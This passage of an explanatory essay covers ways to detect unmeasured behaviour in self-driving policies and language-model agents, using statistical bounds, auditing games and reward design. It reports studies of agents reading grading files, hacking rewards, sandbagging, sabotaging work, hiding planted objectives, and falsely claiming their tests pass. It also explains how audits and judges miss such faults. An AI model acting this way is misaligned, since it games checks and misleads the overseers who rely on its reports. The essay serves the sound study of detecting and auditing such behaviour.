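The method needs a comparison group that behaves differently. If two driving policies learned from the same reward both tailgate, the tailgating won't show up on the map. Comparing them with recorded human drivers would work better, since people leave a much longer gap on average. But that comparison would also bring up many harmless differences that people would have to sort through.

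### Proposing a difference and testing it

A language model can also describe how two policies' behaviour differs. Suppose a team gives it descriptions of 50 clips from an old driving policy and 50 from a new one, and asks what is more common in the new set. The model might output "stays within one second of the car ahead". This is only a guess at first, because almost any two samples differ in some way.

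To test the statement, the team asks a judge to check it on fresh clips without revealing which policy produced them. Suppose it holds for 34 of 100 clips from the new policy and 12 of 100 from the old one. The difference is 22 percentage points, nearly four times its standard error of about 5.7 points. That is convincing even if the model proposed 20 statements and one of them could have looked good by luck.

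An imperfect judge does less harm when it compares two policies than when it estimates a rate. If it wrongly flags one clip in ten, it inflates the counts for both policies, but it can't create a difference between them unless it makes more mistakes on one than on the other. People still have to decide whether the difference matters.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies a related idea to the training of language models. It compares changes in a model's responses to real users' prompts with the examples in its training data, and groups similar changes and examples without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. The groups included changes in formatting, longer answers, contaminated training examples, and examples that rightly favoured refusing a request. As the last group shows, the method finds patterns whether or not they are faults, so a person has to look at the results.

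### Behaviour that the transcript leaves out

A judge can't find what isn't in the record. An agent's transcript shows the commands it issued, but a single command can start other programs, open files and contact other computers. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that runs the agent in an isolated environment, records what every program does, including its network traffic, and summarises each run as a graph of commands, files and network addresses.

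The tool found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of the runs that passed all their tests. In 17%, the agent reached the result without using the written guidance it was given, and in 7% it read the files used for grading. Not using the guidance may sometimes be harmless, since an agent that already knows how to do a task has little need of it. Reading the grading files is much harder to excuse, and a judge that saw only the agent's own account of its work could easily miss it.

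## How much may remain after a review finds nothing?

Even a careful review covers only part of what a system does, and reviewers miss things. A few simple statistical methods can estimate how much undesirable behaviour may remain. Researchers can also test the reviewers by planting a fault and seeing whether anyone finds it.

### No cases in 300 transcripts

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen transcripts from a coding agent and find no cheating. If the agent cheats in a share p of its runs, the chance of drawing 300 honest ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the result. For any reasonably large number of transcripts n, the rule of three gives:

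95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

An upper bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 cases of cheating in a million runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that models with similar benchmark scores may differ by an order of magnitude in how many failures they produce in use. To lower the bound to one in a million, reviewers would have to read three million transcripts and find no cheating, and the first 300 alone would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each.

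The rule assumes that the transcripts are a random sample of the runs that matter, that the runs are independent, and that reviewers recognise every case of cheating they read. In medicine, where the rule is common, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from its finding none. If reviewers recognise only half of the cheating they read, the bound doubles to 2%. If they recognise none of it, 300 clean transcripts provide no information about the rate.

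In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviours that are too rare to show up in a normal test sample. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model responds with a particular bad behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probabilities they observe grow predictably with the number of prompts, so they can extrapolate to larger numbers. Their forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. However, the method needs a target behaviour, so it doesn't help with faults that nobody has thought of.

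### Kinds of fault seen only once

Most reviews do find something, and then the question is what else there is to find. Suppose reviewers have flagged 500 instances of undesirable behaviour and sorted them into kinds, and five of the kinds have only one instance each. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, is:

chance that the next flagged instance is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / instances flagged = 5 / 500 = 1%

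This works because if a reviewer set aside one of the 500 instances at random and looked at it last, it would be of a new kind only if it was the sole example of its kind. That is true of five of the instances.

Böhme (2018) applied this estimate to software testing in *STADS*. A program called AFL fed randomly altered images to a widely used image-reading library and recorded which path each one took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, there were 447 paths that only one input had taken, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After a day it was below one in a million. AFL had found no crashes, and an input that crashed the library would have counted as taking a new path. Böhme therefore treats the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a crash.

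The 1% is a rough figure because it is based on only five kinds seen once. Another sample of 500 could easily have contained two such kinds, or nine. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guaranteed margin of error for the estimate, which is about 23 percentage points for 500 instances at 95% confidence. That is the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort instances into kinds. If they decide that two of the five are variants of a common fault, it falls to 0.6%.

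The 1% is a share of the instances reviewers would flag, not of all runs or of the kinds of fault. Suppose 2% of runs contain something reviewers would flag. A million runs would then contain 20,000 such instances, and about 200 would be of kinds the review never saw. Those 200 could belong to ten kinds of fault or to a hundred, and some could be far more serious than anything the review found.

Böhme estimates the number of missing kinds with another formula from ecology, Chao1. For large samples, the estimate is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number of kinds seen twice. If the reviewers had seen five kinds once and four kinds twice, they would be missing about 25 / 8, or roughly three kinds.

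These formulas work best when earlier finds don't affect where people look next. AFL concentrates on inputs that have already reached new code, and this once made a forecast too low. Ten minutes into the test, AFL had executed 70.5% of the library's code. It was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. Human reviewers adapt too, since someone who has just noticed one tailgating car will check the gap in every later clip.

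### Two reviewers and their overlap

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two reviewers who read the same transcripts without consulting each other. Suppose one finds 12 kinds of fault and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. Together they have found 16. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12 kinds, so if that reviewer finds about half of everything, 10 must be about half of the total:

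estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

So about four kinds remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

METR compared two filters. One found four cases of reward hacking and the other found three, with two cases in common, so the formula gives an estimated total of six, one more than METR knew about.

The formula assumes that a fault found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This fails when some kinds of fault are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose there are 50 kinds, of which 10 are easy to find and 40 are hard. The first reviewer finds eight easy kinds and four hard ones, and the second finds seven and three. On average, they will have about 5.6 easy kinds and 0.3 hard ones in common. They will therefore report 12 and 10 kinds with about 6 in common,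 as before, and conclude that there are 20 kinds when there are 50. Nearly all the overlap comes from easy kinds, so it makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on traffic law and the other on comfort, they may find only four kinds of fault in common, which raises the estimate to 30. The estimate also rises if the reviewers use different names for the same fault. But when reviewers have similar training, and especially when they are judge models that share blind spots, the estimate is more likely to be too low.

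None of these three estimates covers behaviour that reviewers can't recognise. If the clips show the road from above without a speed reading, reviewers may pass 300 tailgating cars, and the rule of three would then put the rate of tailgating below 1%. The estimates also don't cover behaviour that appears only in deployment, such as a tailgating car crashing when the driver ahead brakes hard. Böhme sets the same conditions for software testing, where the results hold only for inputs the testing program could have generated and faults the checking program can identify.

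### Stopping when nothing new turns up

Researchers who sort interviews into themes have long faced a similar problem, because they must decide when they have done enough interviews. They usually stop at saturation, when new material no longer adds new themes. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to a 1967 book by the sociologists Glaser and Strauss, who defined it more narrowly as the point at which new data no longer help to develop a category in the theory a researcher is building.

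*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes several attempts to find how many interviews it takes before new ones stop adding themes. In one set of 60 interviews, researchers had found all the themes by the twelfth, though the people they interviewed were fairly similar and the questions were focused. A study across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40 interviews. One team proposed analysing an initial batch of, say, 10 interviews, then stopping once three more in a row add nothing new. A review of transcripts could easily adopt this rule.

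*Open-ended interview questions and saturation* describes the critics' statistical objection that small samples pick up only the most common themes. Under the 10-plus-3 rule, a fault that occurs in 10% of transcripts has a 25% chance of being absent from all 13, and a fault that occurs in 1% has an 88% chance. Even if half of all transcripts still contained something new, three in a row would contain nothing new one time in eight.

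Researchers also disagree about what saturation means. *Saturation in qualitative research* distinguishes four versions according to what stops changing: the theory, the list of themes, the examples of themes chosen in advance, or the data in general. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* finds that some authors treat several of these as the same while others define them differently. *Applying a mixed methods design to test saturation for qualitative data* precisely defines saturation as the point when the set of themes a study has found equals the set of themes that matter, but researchers who are still looking for themes don't know what is in the second set.

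Saturation is a sensible rule for deciding when a list of common faults is good enough to use, but it is weak evidence that the list includes the rare ones.

### Planting a known fault

A more direct check is to plant faults and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose a team hides ten faults in a set of transcripts, and reviewers find eight of them along with 16 natural ones. If they find natural faults at the same rate, there are about 16 / 0.8 = 20 natural faults in all. But with only ten planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewers' true success rate is 44% to 97%, so there could be 16 to 36 natural faults.

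Planting known faults can also show which ones reviewers can see. A driving team could mix in clips in which the car follows the one ahead by 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 seconds, some with a speed reading and some without. If nobody objects to the 0.4-second clips without a speed reading, the team knows that a clean review of such clips is no evidence that the car isn't tailgating.

For language models, researchers plant the fault in the model itself. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then ask people who don't know what it is to investigate. In a 2025 game at Anthropic, the model had a hidden reward-hacking objective and had been trained to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected it. This was encouraging, but it was only four attempts to find a single fault. The game also included no harmless models,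 so it didn't test whether the teams would have raised a false alarm.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during an evaluation. One team trained five models. Some sandbagged, and others were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators could not reliably tell the two groups apart.

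A later game at Anthropic went better, though the fault was more obvious. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign models. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Petri, the automated auditor described earlier, produced about 2,100 transcripts, and one researcher, who had two hours to study the results, classified all five models correctly.

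Petri's overall report and average scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the summaries of individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, because auditors might have to measure its average performance instead of looking for a damning transcript.

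### Many planted faults, many attempts

A game with human teams takes a lot of work, and nobody can play it again once they know the answer, so researchers also use AI investigators. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a language model, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and hard-coding the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the model not to confess, which makes 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

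| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another language model wrote varied prompts for the investigator. More information did not always help. Investigators with the Petri reports, which came from scenarios largely about high-stakes sabotage, tended to pursue ideas from those reports and asked the model fewer questions of their own. Investigators with the honesty tool followed false leads because the tool made models report faults they didn't have.

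A review can also find nothing when the investigators already have the evidence. In the model that hard-coded test results, one tool pointed to internal features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigators followed up with general questions about puzzles and failed to identify the behaviour.

### Planting an opportunity

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants opportunities to cheat rather than faults. Agents play text games, such as Wordle, with access to a simulated file system. The files contain the solution, a copy of the game's code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's private instructions. Ordinary code records whether the agent uses any of these, so nobody has to read the transcript. Across 12 models, the average rate of cheating was 17.2%.

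The experiments score agents, not reviewers. But the software records which runs contain a planted hack, so a team could give the transcripts to its reviewers or judge models and count how many of the hacks they catch.

The results also show that a clean record may mean little. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution in 55 runs, but if the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% by the rule of three. The same model exploited the bugs in 28% of runs, so its good record with one kind of opportunity did not carry over to another.

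In a separate Wordle experiment, Qwen3.6 and Kimi K2.5 read the solution file in every run when the prompt told them where it was. They never read it when they had to list the files to find it. A tester who had tried only the second version would have concluded that neither model cheats.

The method detects only the hacks that somebody planted, and it works badly in complicated software that already has bugs. It can also count an agent as hacking for merely opening a file while exploring.

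### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Success in finding planted faults is evidence about natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find, and researchers disagree about which are harder. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted faults may be easier, because brief training on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of the model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. Treutlein and colleagues add that their saboteurs may have revealed their intentions unusually readily because of how they were trained.

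Taylor and colleagues point out that planted faults may also be harder to find. They trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that developed the same habit by itself might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, though it might also resist investigation more cleverly.

AuditBench shows that the way a fault is planted greatly affects how often investigators find it. When the researchers trained a model on documents describing its behaviour and used the milder training against confessing, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on average. When they trained it on examples of the same 14 behaviours and explicitly penalised confessions, the rate was 22.2%. A success rate from planted faults therefore can't be assumed to hold for natural ones, and it is safer to plant faults in several ways and report the lowest rate as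 well as the average.

A team can only plant faults it has thought of. If it never considered following distance, it won't plant a tailgating car, and its reviewers may do very well on the faults it did plant. One remedy is to test reviewers on natural faults that somebody discovered later, such as the sycophancy in a version of GPT-4o, as long as the reviewers hadn't heard about it. But someone eventually noticed these faults too, so they are probably easier to find than the ones nobody has noticed yet.

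## What should be done once an unmeasured behaviour is found?

Suppose reviewers have noticed that a motorway policy drives 0.4 seconds behind other cars. The team can add a test for headway, add a term to the reward, train the policy to drive more like humans, or remove the actions that make tailgating possible. With a language-model agent, they could also forbid the behaviour in the prompt, but the agents in Matter's first experiment still fabricated packages in most runs that included a rule against it.

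### Turning an observation into a test

The test needs a threshold, and the team could take one from Austrian law. According to *Safety distance*, an Austrian government information page on oesterreich.gv.at, a driver caught following at 0.2 to 0.4 seconds gets a fine and an entry on their licence, and a driver below 0.2 seconds loses the licence for at least six months. The tailgating car is right at the 0.4-second limit, so suppose the team chooses a stricter threshold of 1 second.

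Any such number is unreliable in dense traffic. A lane that carries 2,400 vehicles an hour has one passing every 1.5 seconds. At 25 m/s, a 4.5-metre car takes 0.18 seconds to go by, which leaves an average headway of 1.32 seconds. Many ordinary drivers in that lane will be below 1 second, so a 1-second minimum would flag them. In a traffic jam, the same minimum can miss cars that are very close together. A car moving at 1 m/s, 1.2 metres from the bumper ahead, has a headway of 1.2 seconds and would meet it.

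The seconds after a cut-in are harder still. If another driver moves in 12 metres ahead at the same speed of 30 m/s, the self-driving car's headway drops to 0.4 seconds. The car needs another 18 metres to get back to 1 second. If it slows by 2 m/s, waits for the gap to open and speeds up again, changing speed at 1 m/s², this takes 11 seconds. A test of the shortest headway would fail the car, even though the other driver caused the short gap and the car reopened it gently.

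UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems (reproduced by the legal database Lexploria) partly addresses both problems. It sets the minimum following distance as the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that varies with speed. If another vehicle cuts in or the lead vehicle slows down, the system must restore the distance "at the next available opportunity", without harsh braking except in an emergency. Although a person can apply that phrase as written, it would have to be turned into a number for a program. A judge model that decides which driving rules apply could make the exception case by case, but it would make mistakes of its own.

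The team might therefore count only the time when the car is travelling above 10 m/s and no other vehicle has moved in ahead of it for at least 11 seconds. The policy fails if its headway is below 1 second for more than 5% of that time. The tailgating car fails because its headway is below 1 second for all of that time.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for behavioural tests of AI agents, define formally what such a test should achieve. Let M be the existing measure of success, φ the property people care about and T the new test, which someone calculates from trajectories. For any two policies π₁ and π₂ with the same M:

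if φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂), then T(π₁) ≠ T(π₂)

For the two motorway cars, M is the result of the six original tests, φ is whether the car follows considerately, and T is the share of time its headway is below 1 second. The definition requires T to differ whenever φ does, but T may also differ between two equally considerate cars. For example, the shortest headway would satisfy the definition, but a considerate car would fail that test if another car cut in front of it. A team therefore has to check for false alarms separately.

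Cherep and colleagues consider it good practice for an engineer to look at a few trajectories after training, even when the scores seem fine. But they don't consider it enough, because small samples are unreliable, the inspection is unsystematic, and people tend to see what they already believe. A written test gives the same result whoever runs it, and a computer can apply it to thousands of hours of driving.

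*Position* also recommends deliberately changing the environment to see how the behaviour responds. In one of its examples, a customer-service agent that reacts identically to simple and complicated complaints is probably following a script. A driving team could run the policy at several speeds. If the gap stays at 12 metres at every speed, the policy is keeping a fixed distance and not adjusting for speed. *Position* is a position paper that argues for this approach, and it doesn't measure how much more the approach finds than a few hours of watching.

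The new test takes some labour and raises some false alarms, and it doesn't change how the car drives. It also detects only tailgating, so its result will be the same whether or not the policy dazzles other drivers with its headlights.

### Adding a term to the reward

The team can change the policy by penalising what the test measures. In the earlier example, tailgating increased the fast-reacting car's reward by 0.02 units per kilometre. With a penalty of 0.05 for each kilometre driven below 1 second, tailgating would instead reduce its reward by 0.03 units per kilometre.

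The reward then favours staying just above 1 second, but not leaving more room when the road is wet or the driver ahead seems nervous. The new rule may also have a loophole. Suppose the programmer restarts the 11-second allowance whenever a new vehicle appears ahead, without checking which vehicle changed lanes. The car could keep restarting it by changing lanes itself, about three times per kilometre at 30 m/s. If smooth lane changes carry no penalty and close following still keeps other drivers out, the car keeps its 0.02 and also weaves through traffic. The programmer can close that loophole once someone notices it, but patching a reward this way is the trial and error that Knox and colleagues warn about.

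A judge's verdict can replace a formula when the behaviour is hard to measure. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that solve tasks on a computer's command line. Such an agent might claim that its tests pass without having run them. If its work happens to be correct, training on test results alone rewards the unfounded claim along with the work.

They first looked for recurring mistakes in a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They ran it on 2,017 tasks while a stronger model flagged each step that made failure more likely and supplied a correction so that the run could continue. A third model sorted the 12,746 flagged steps into types. Eight types covered 52.1% of the flagged steps, and at least one of the eight appeared in three-quarters of the tasks. These types included making false claims about tests, repeating a failed command without fixing the cause, and printing a binary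 file as text.

During training, each run starts just before a point where the model once made one of these mistakes. To recreate that point, Tian and colleagues rerun the earlier commands and keep the case only if every output matches the record, which left 219 of 640 cases. A judge model reads the agent's next five steps along with a definition of the mistake. The reward is then:

reward = 1 if all tests pass and the judge finds the mistake absent, otherwise 0

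Tian and colleagues measured four of the eight mistakes on new cases, using both the judge from training and a second model that had not supplied any reward. The average rate fell by 43% to 57%. The table shows how often the agent made false claims about tests. The middle column shows the rate for TMax-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same original model using test results alone.

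| Judge | Original model | Trained on tests alone | Trained with MiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, used in training | 26.7% | 22.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, not used for the reward | 29.8% | 28.4% | 11.7% |

The rate fell under both judges, so the agent probably did more than learn to score well with one of them. However, the second judge wasn't fully independent, because the same model had flagged the original mistakes. Training on tests alone also raised the rate of printing binary files as text from 4.1% of samples in the original model to 21.9% in TMax-4B. With MiRL, the rate was about 5%.

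The stricter reward, which added the judge's verdict, raised the agent's score by 6.5 points on the benchmark Terminal-Bench Lite and by 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Tian and colleagues trained only one model, once with each method, so another run might give different gains.

One drawback is that rewards become rarer. In 42.2% of the groups of runs that the training compares, every run got zero, so there was nothing to learn from. With test results alone, the figure was 27.3%. The models that find and judge the mistakes also cost money to use.

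The remaining 47.9% of flagged steps got no targeted training. The judge also reads only five steps, so an agent that made the same mistake on the sixth could still get the full reward. More importantly for unmeasured behaviour, the model that flagged mistakes had instructions to ignore anything that didn't make failure more likely. It would not have flagged sloppy documentation in a working program, or tailgating by a car that always stops in time.

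### Staying close to human driving

A team can train the policy to drive roughly as people do, instead of writing a rule for following distance. The policy may then learn habits that nobody thought to specify.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested whether human data would teach a car to keep a safe distance. The reward was 1 for reaching a goal and deliberately omitted distance. They had reason to expect tailgating without the human data, because in self-play every other car is a copy of the same policy. A car can predict copies of itself well, so it may drive much closer to them than people's comfort and reaction times allow.

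They first trained a reference policy τ to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. Then they trained a new policy π by self-play, with a penalty for differing from the reference:

training loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × D

D = sum over all actions a of τ(a) × ln(τ(a) / π(a))

D is the KL divergence, which is zero when both policies choose every action with the same probability. It becomes large when π hardly ever does something that the reference does often. Suppose that at a certain headway the reference eases off with probability 0.8 and holds its speed with probability 0.2. If π eases off with probability 0.1, D is 1.36, but if that probability is 0.6, D is only 0.09. The number λ sets how much weight D gets. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used 0.06, which pulls π only gently towards the reference.

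On new scenes with recorded human traffic, the share of cars that collided fell from 27.3% to 14.7%. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 random scenarios and concluded that the new cars anticipated human drivers better and kept further away from them. But 9.3% left the road, compared with 7.0% without the penalty, apparently because the policy copied some bad actions from its reference. They say it isn't clear whether the penalty can make up for everything missing from the reward.

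*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) later used a much faster simulator to train policies on 20 billion steps of experience, again with as little as 30 minutes of recorded driving. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

| | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
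| At-fault collisions with recorded traffic | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Cars that left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Policies trained with human data also kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions. Another system, GIGAFLOW, had needed nine separately tuned reward terms to drive naturally and cautiously. The cars trained with human data took longer, about 6.4 seconds per scene instead of 3.8, but much of that increase is intended, since people don't usually try to arrive as fast as possible. On the 200 hardest scenes, their at-fault collision rate was still 2.1% to 2.8%.

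The finding about following distance comes from watching videos. Cornelisse and colleagues did not report headways, so the new policies might keep a headway of 2 seconds or only 0.8.

Human drivers also tailgate, and Austria has a scale of penalties for it. The reference policy has to learn what to do at a gap of 0.4 seconds from drivers who were already that close, some of whom were content to stay there. Both studies took their demonstrations only from the autonomous test vehicle that recorded each scene, because its positions were the most accurate. That vehicle may have left more room than the drivers around it, so a policy trained on recordings of ordinary traffic might tailgate more.

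A team that treats resemblance to people as the goal can end up rewarding human mistakes and even errors in the recorded data. Cornelisse examined a popular realism score for simulated drivers in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. In 5,000 scenes of recorded traffic, 4.2% of trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. She attributes the collisions almost entirely to errors in the data. A hypothetical policy that followed the recorded trajectories exactly but never crashed or left the road scored 0.72, well below one that also copied the crashes and departures from the road. She suggests making safety a separate requirement and measuring resemblance only in normal driving.

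Human data can't help much with situations that people rarely face or with faults that most people share. If nearly everyone in the recordings follows closely in the rain, a policy that stays close to their behaviour will too.

### Making the behaviour impossible

The most direct response is to remove the objectionable actions. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) did this for violent braking and steering. In the simulator it used, a policy chooses from 91 combinations of acceleration and steering rate every tenth of a second, and it can go from full braking to full throttle in one step. Policies had learned to avoid collisions by making last-moment swerves that no passenger would accept.

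Their method calculates, at every step, which commands would keep acceleration and jerk within limits taken from aggressive human driving. It then spreads the 91 choices across that range. A fixed set of choices works badly because sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed. If the limit is 3 m/s², a car can take a curve with a 33-metre radius at 10 m/s but needs a 300-metre radius at 30 m/s. Capping excessive commands at the limit would make many steering choices identical at high speed and leave the policy with little fine control.

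| | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 98.7% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Limits of aggressive human driving | 96.9% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Limits of normal human driving | 92.7% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Adding limits cut the share of steps on which the cars exceeded the aggressive bounds from well over a quarter to almost none. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider the loss in performance small. That is fair for goals reached under the looser limits, but the collision rate more than tripled. They argue that the rate without limits was misleadingly low because it depended on manoeuvres that a real car shouldn't make.

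A hard limit doesn't train the policy to drive gently. With the aggressive limits in place, the cars spent about 74% of their steps in the aggressive range for acceleration and braking, just inside the boundary. With a reward penalty, the policy will still violate a limit whenever the gain is large enough. Rothenhäusler and colleagues regard the two as complementary, with hard limits ruling out unacceptable behaviour and rewards shaping driving style within those limits.

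Limits on acceleration and jerk don't forbid steady tailgating, which requires no acceleration, but they could discourage it indirectly. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds but can't brake harder than 4.05 m/s², the comfort limit in nuPlan, would need a gap of about 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to stop in time if the driver ahead braked at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s. Tailgating would then sometimes end in a crash, and a large enough collision penalty could outweigh what the car gains from it. But the same limit would prevent the car from braking fully when a child runs into the road. A team can set looser limits for emergencies, but the fast-reacting car could then tailgate safely again.

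The software could rule out tailgating directly by blocking any command that brings headway below 1 second, but cut-ins are a problem here too. If another driver moves in 12 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 m/s would have to slow to 12 m/s at once to meet the limit, which no command can make it do. The limit therefore needs the same kind of exception as the test. Even then, the policy will probably settle at exactly 1 second.

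The equivalent for a coding agent is to make the test files read-only or cut off its internet access. Restrictions like these greatly reduced shortcuts in Thaman's experiments. They can't make an agent write clear documentation, though, because they can only prevent actions.

### Checks that stay out of training

Once headway is part of the reward or the action limits, the headway test mainly shows whether the training or the software worked. A good result is no longer independent evidence that other drivers are comfortable, so the team also needs a check that did not influence the policy. They could ask people to drive ahead of the car in a simulator and rate how it feels, or show clips to reviewers whose labels have never been used in training.

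Using a check to choose between trained policies also weakens it as evidence. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that all have some fault, and a review has a 5% chance of missing the fault in each. If the misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. If the team reviews all 20 and picks one that passes, the pass is much weaker evidence that the policy has no fault than it would be for a single candidate chosen in advance.

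MiRL, for example, saved several versions of its agent during training and kept the one that scored best on Terminal-Bench Lite, so its score of 51.8% is probably slightly inflated. TMax-4B, which scored 47.4%, was chosen in a similar way. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was not used for selection, MiRL's lead was smaller, at 21.1% against 20.2% over 16 runs.

A team could divide its reviewers into two groups, using one group's findings in tests and rewards during development and showing the other group only the policy it intends to release. If the second group finds a new fault, the team will want to train against it. If it does, it will need new reviewers or a different measure for the next candidate. Cherep and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which developers retest each improved policy on data kept out of its training and continue to examine deployed systems for properties that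 nobody has tested.
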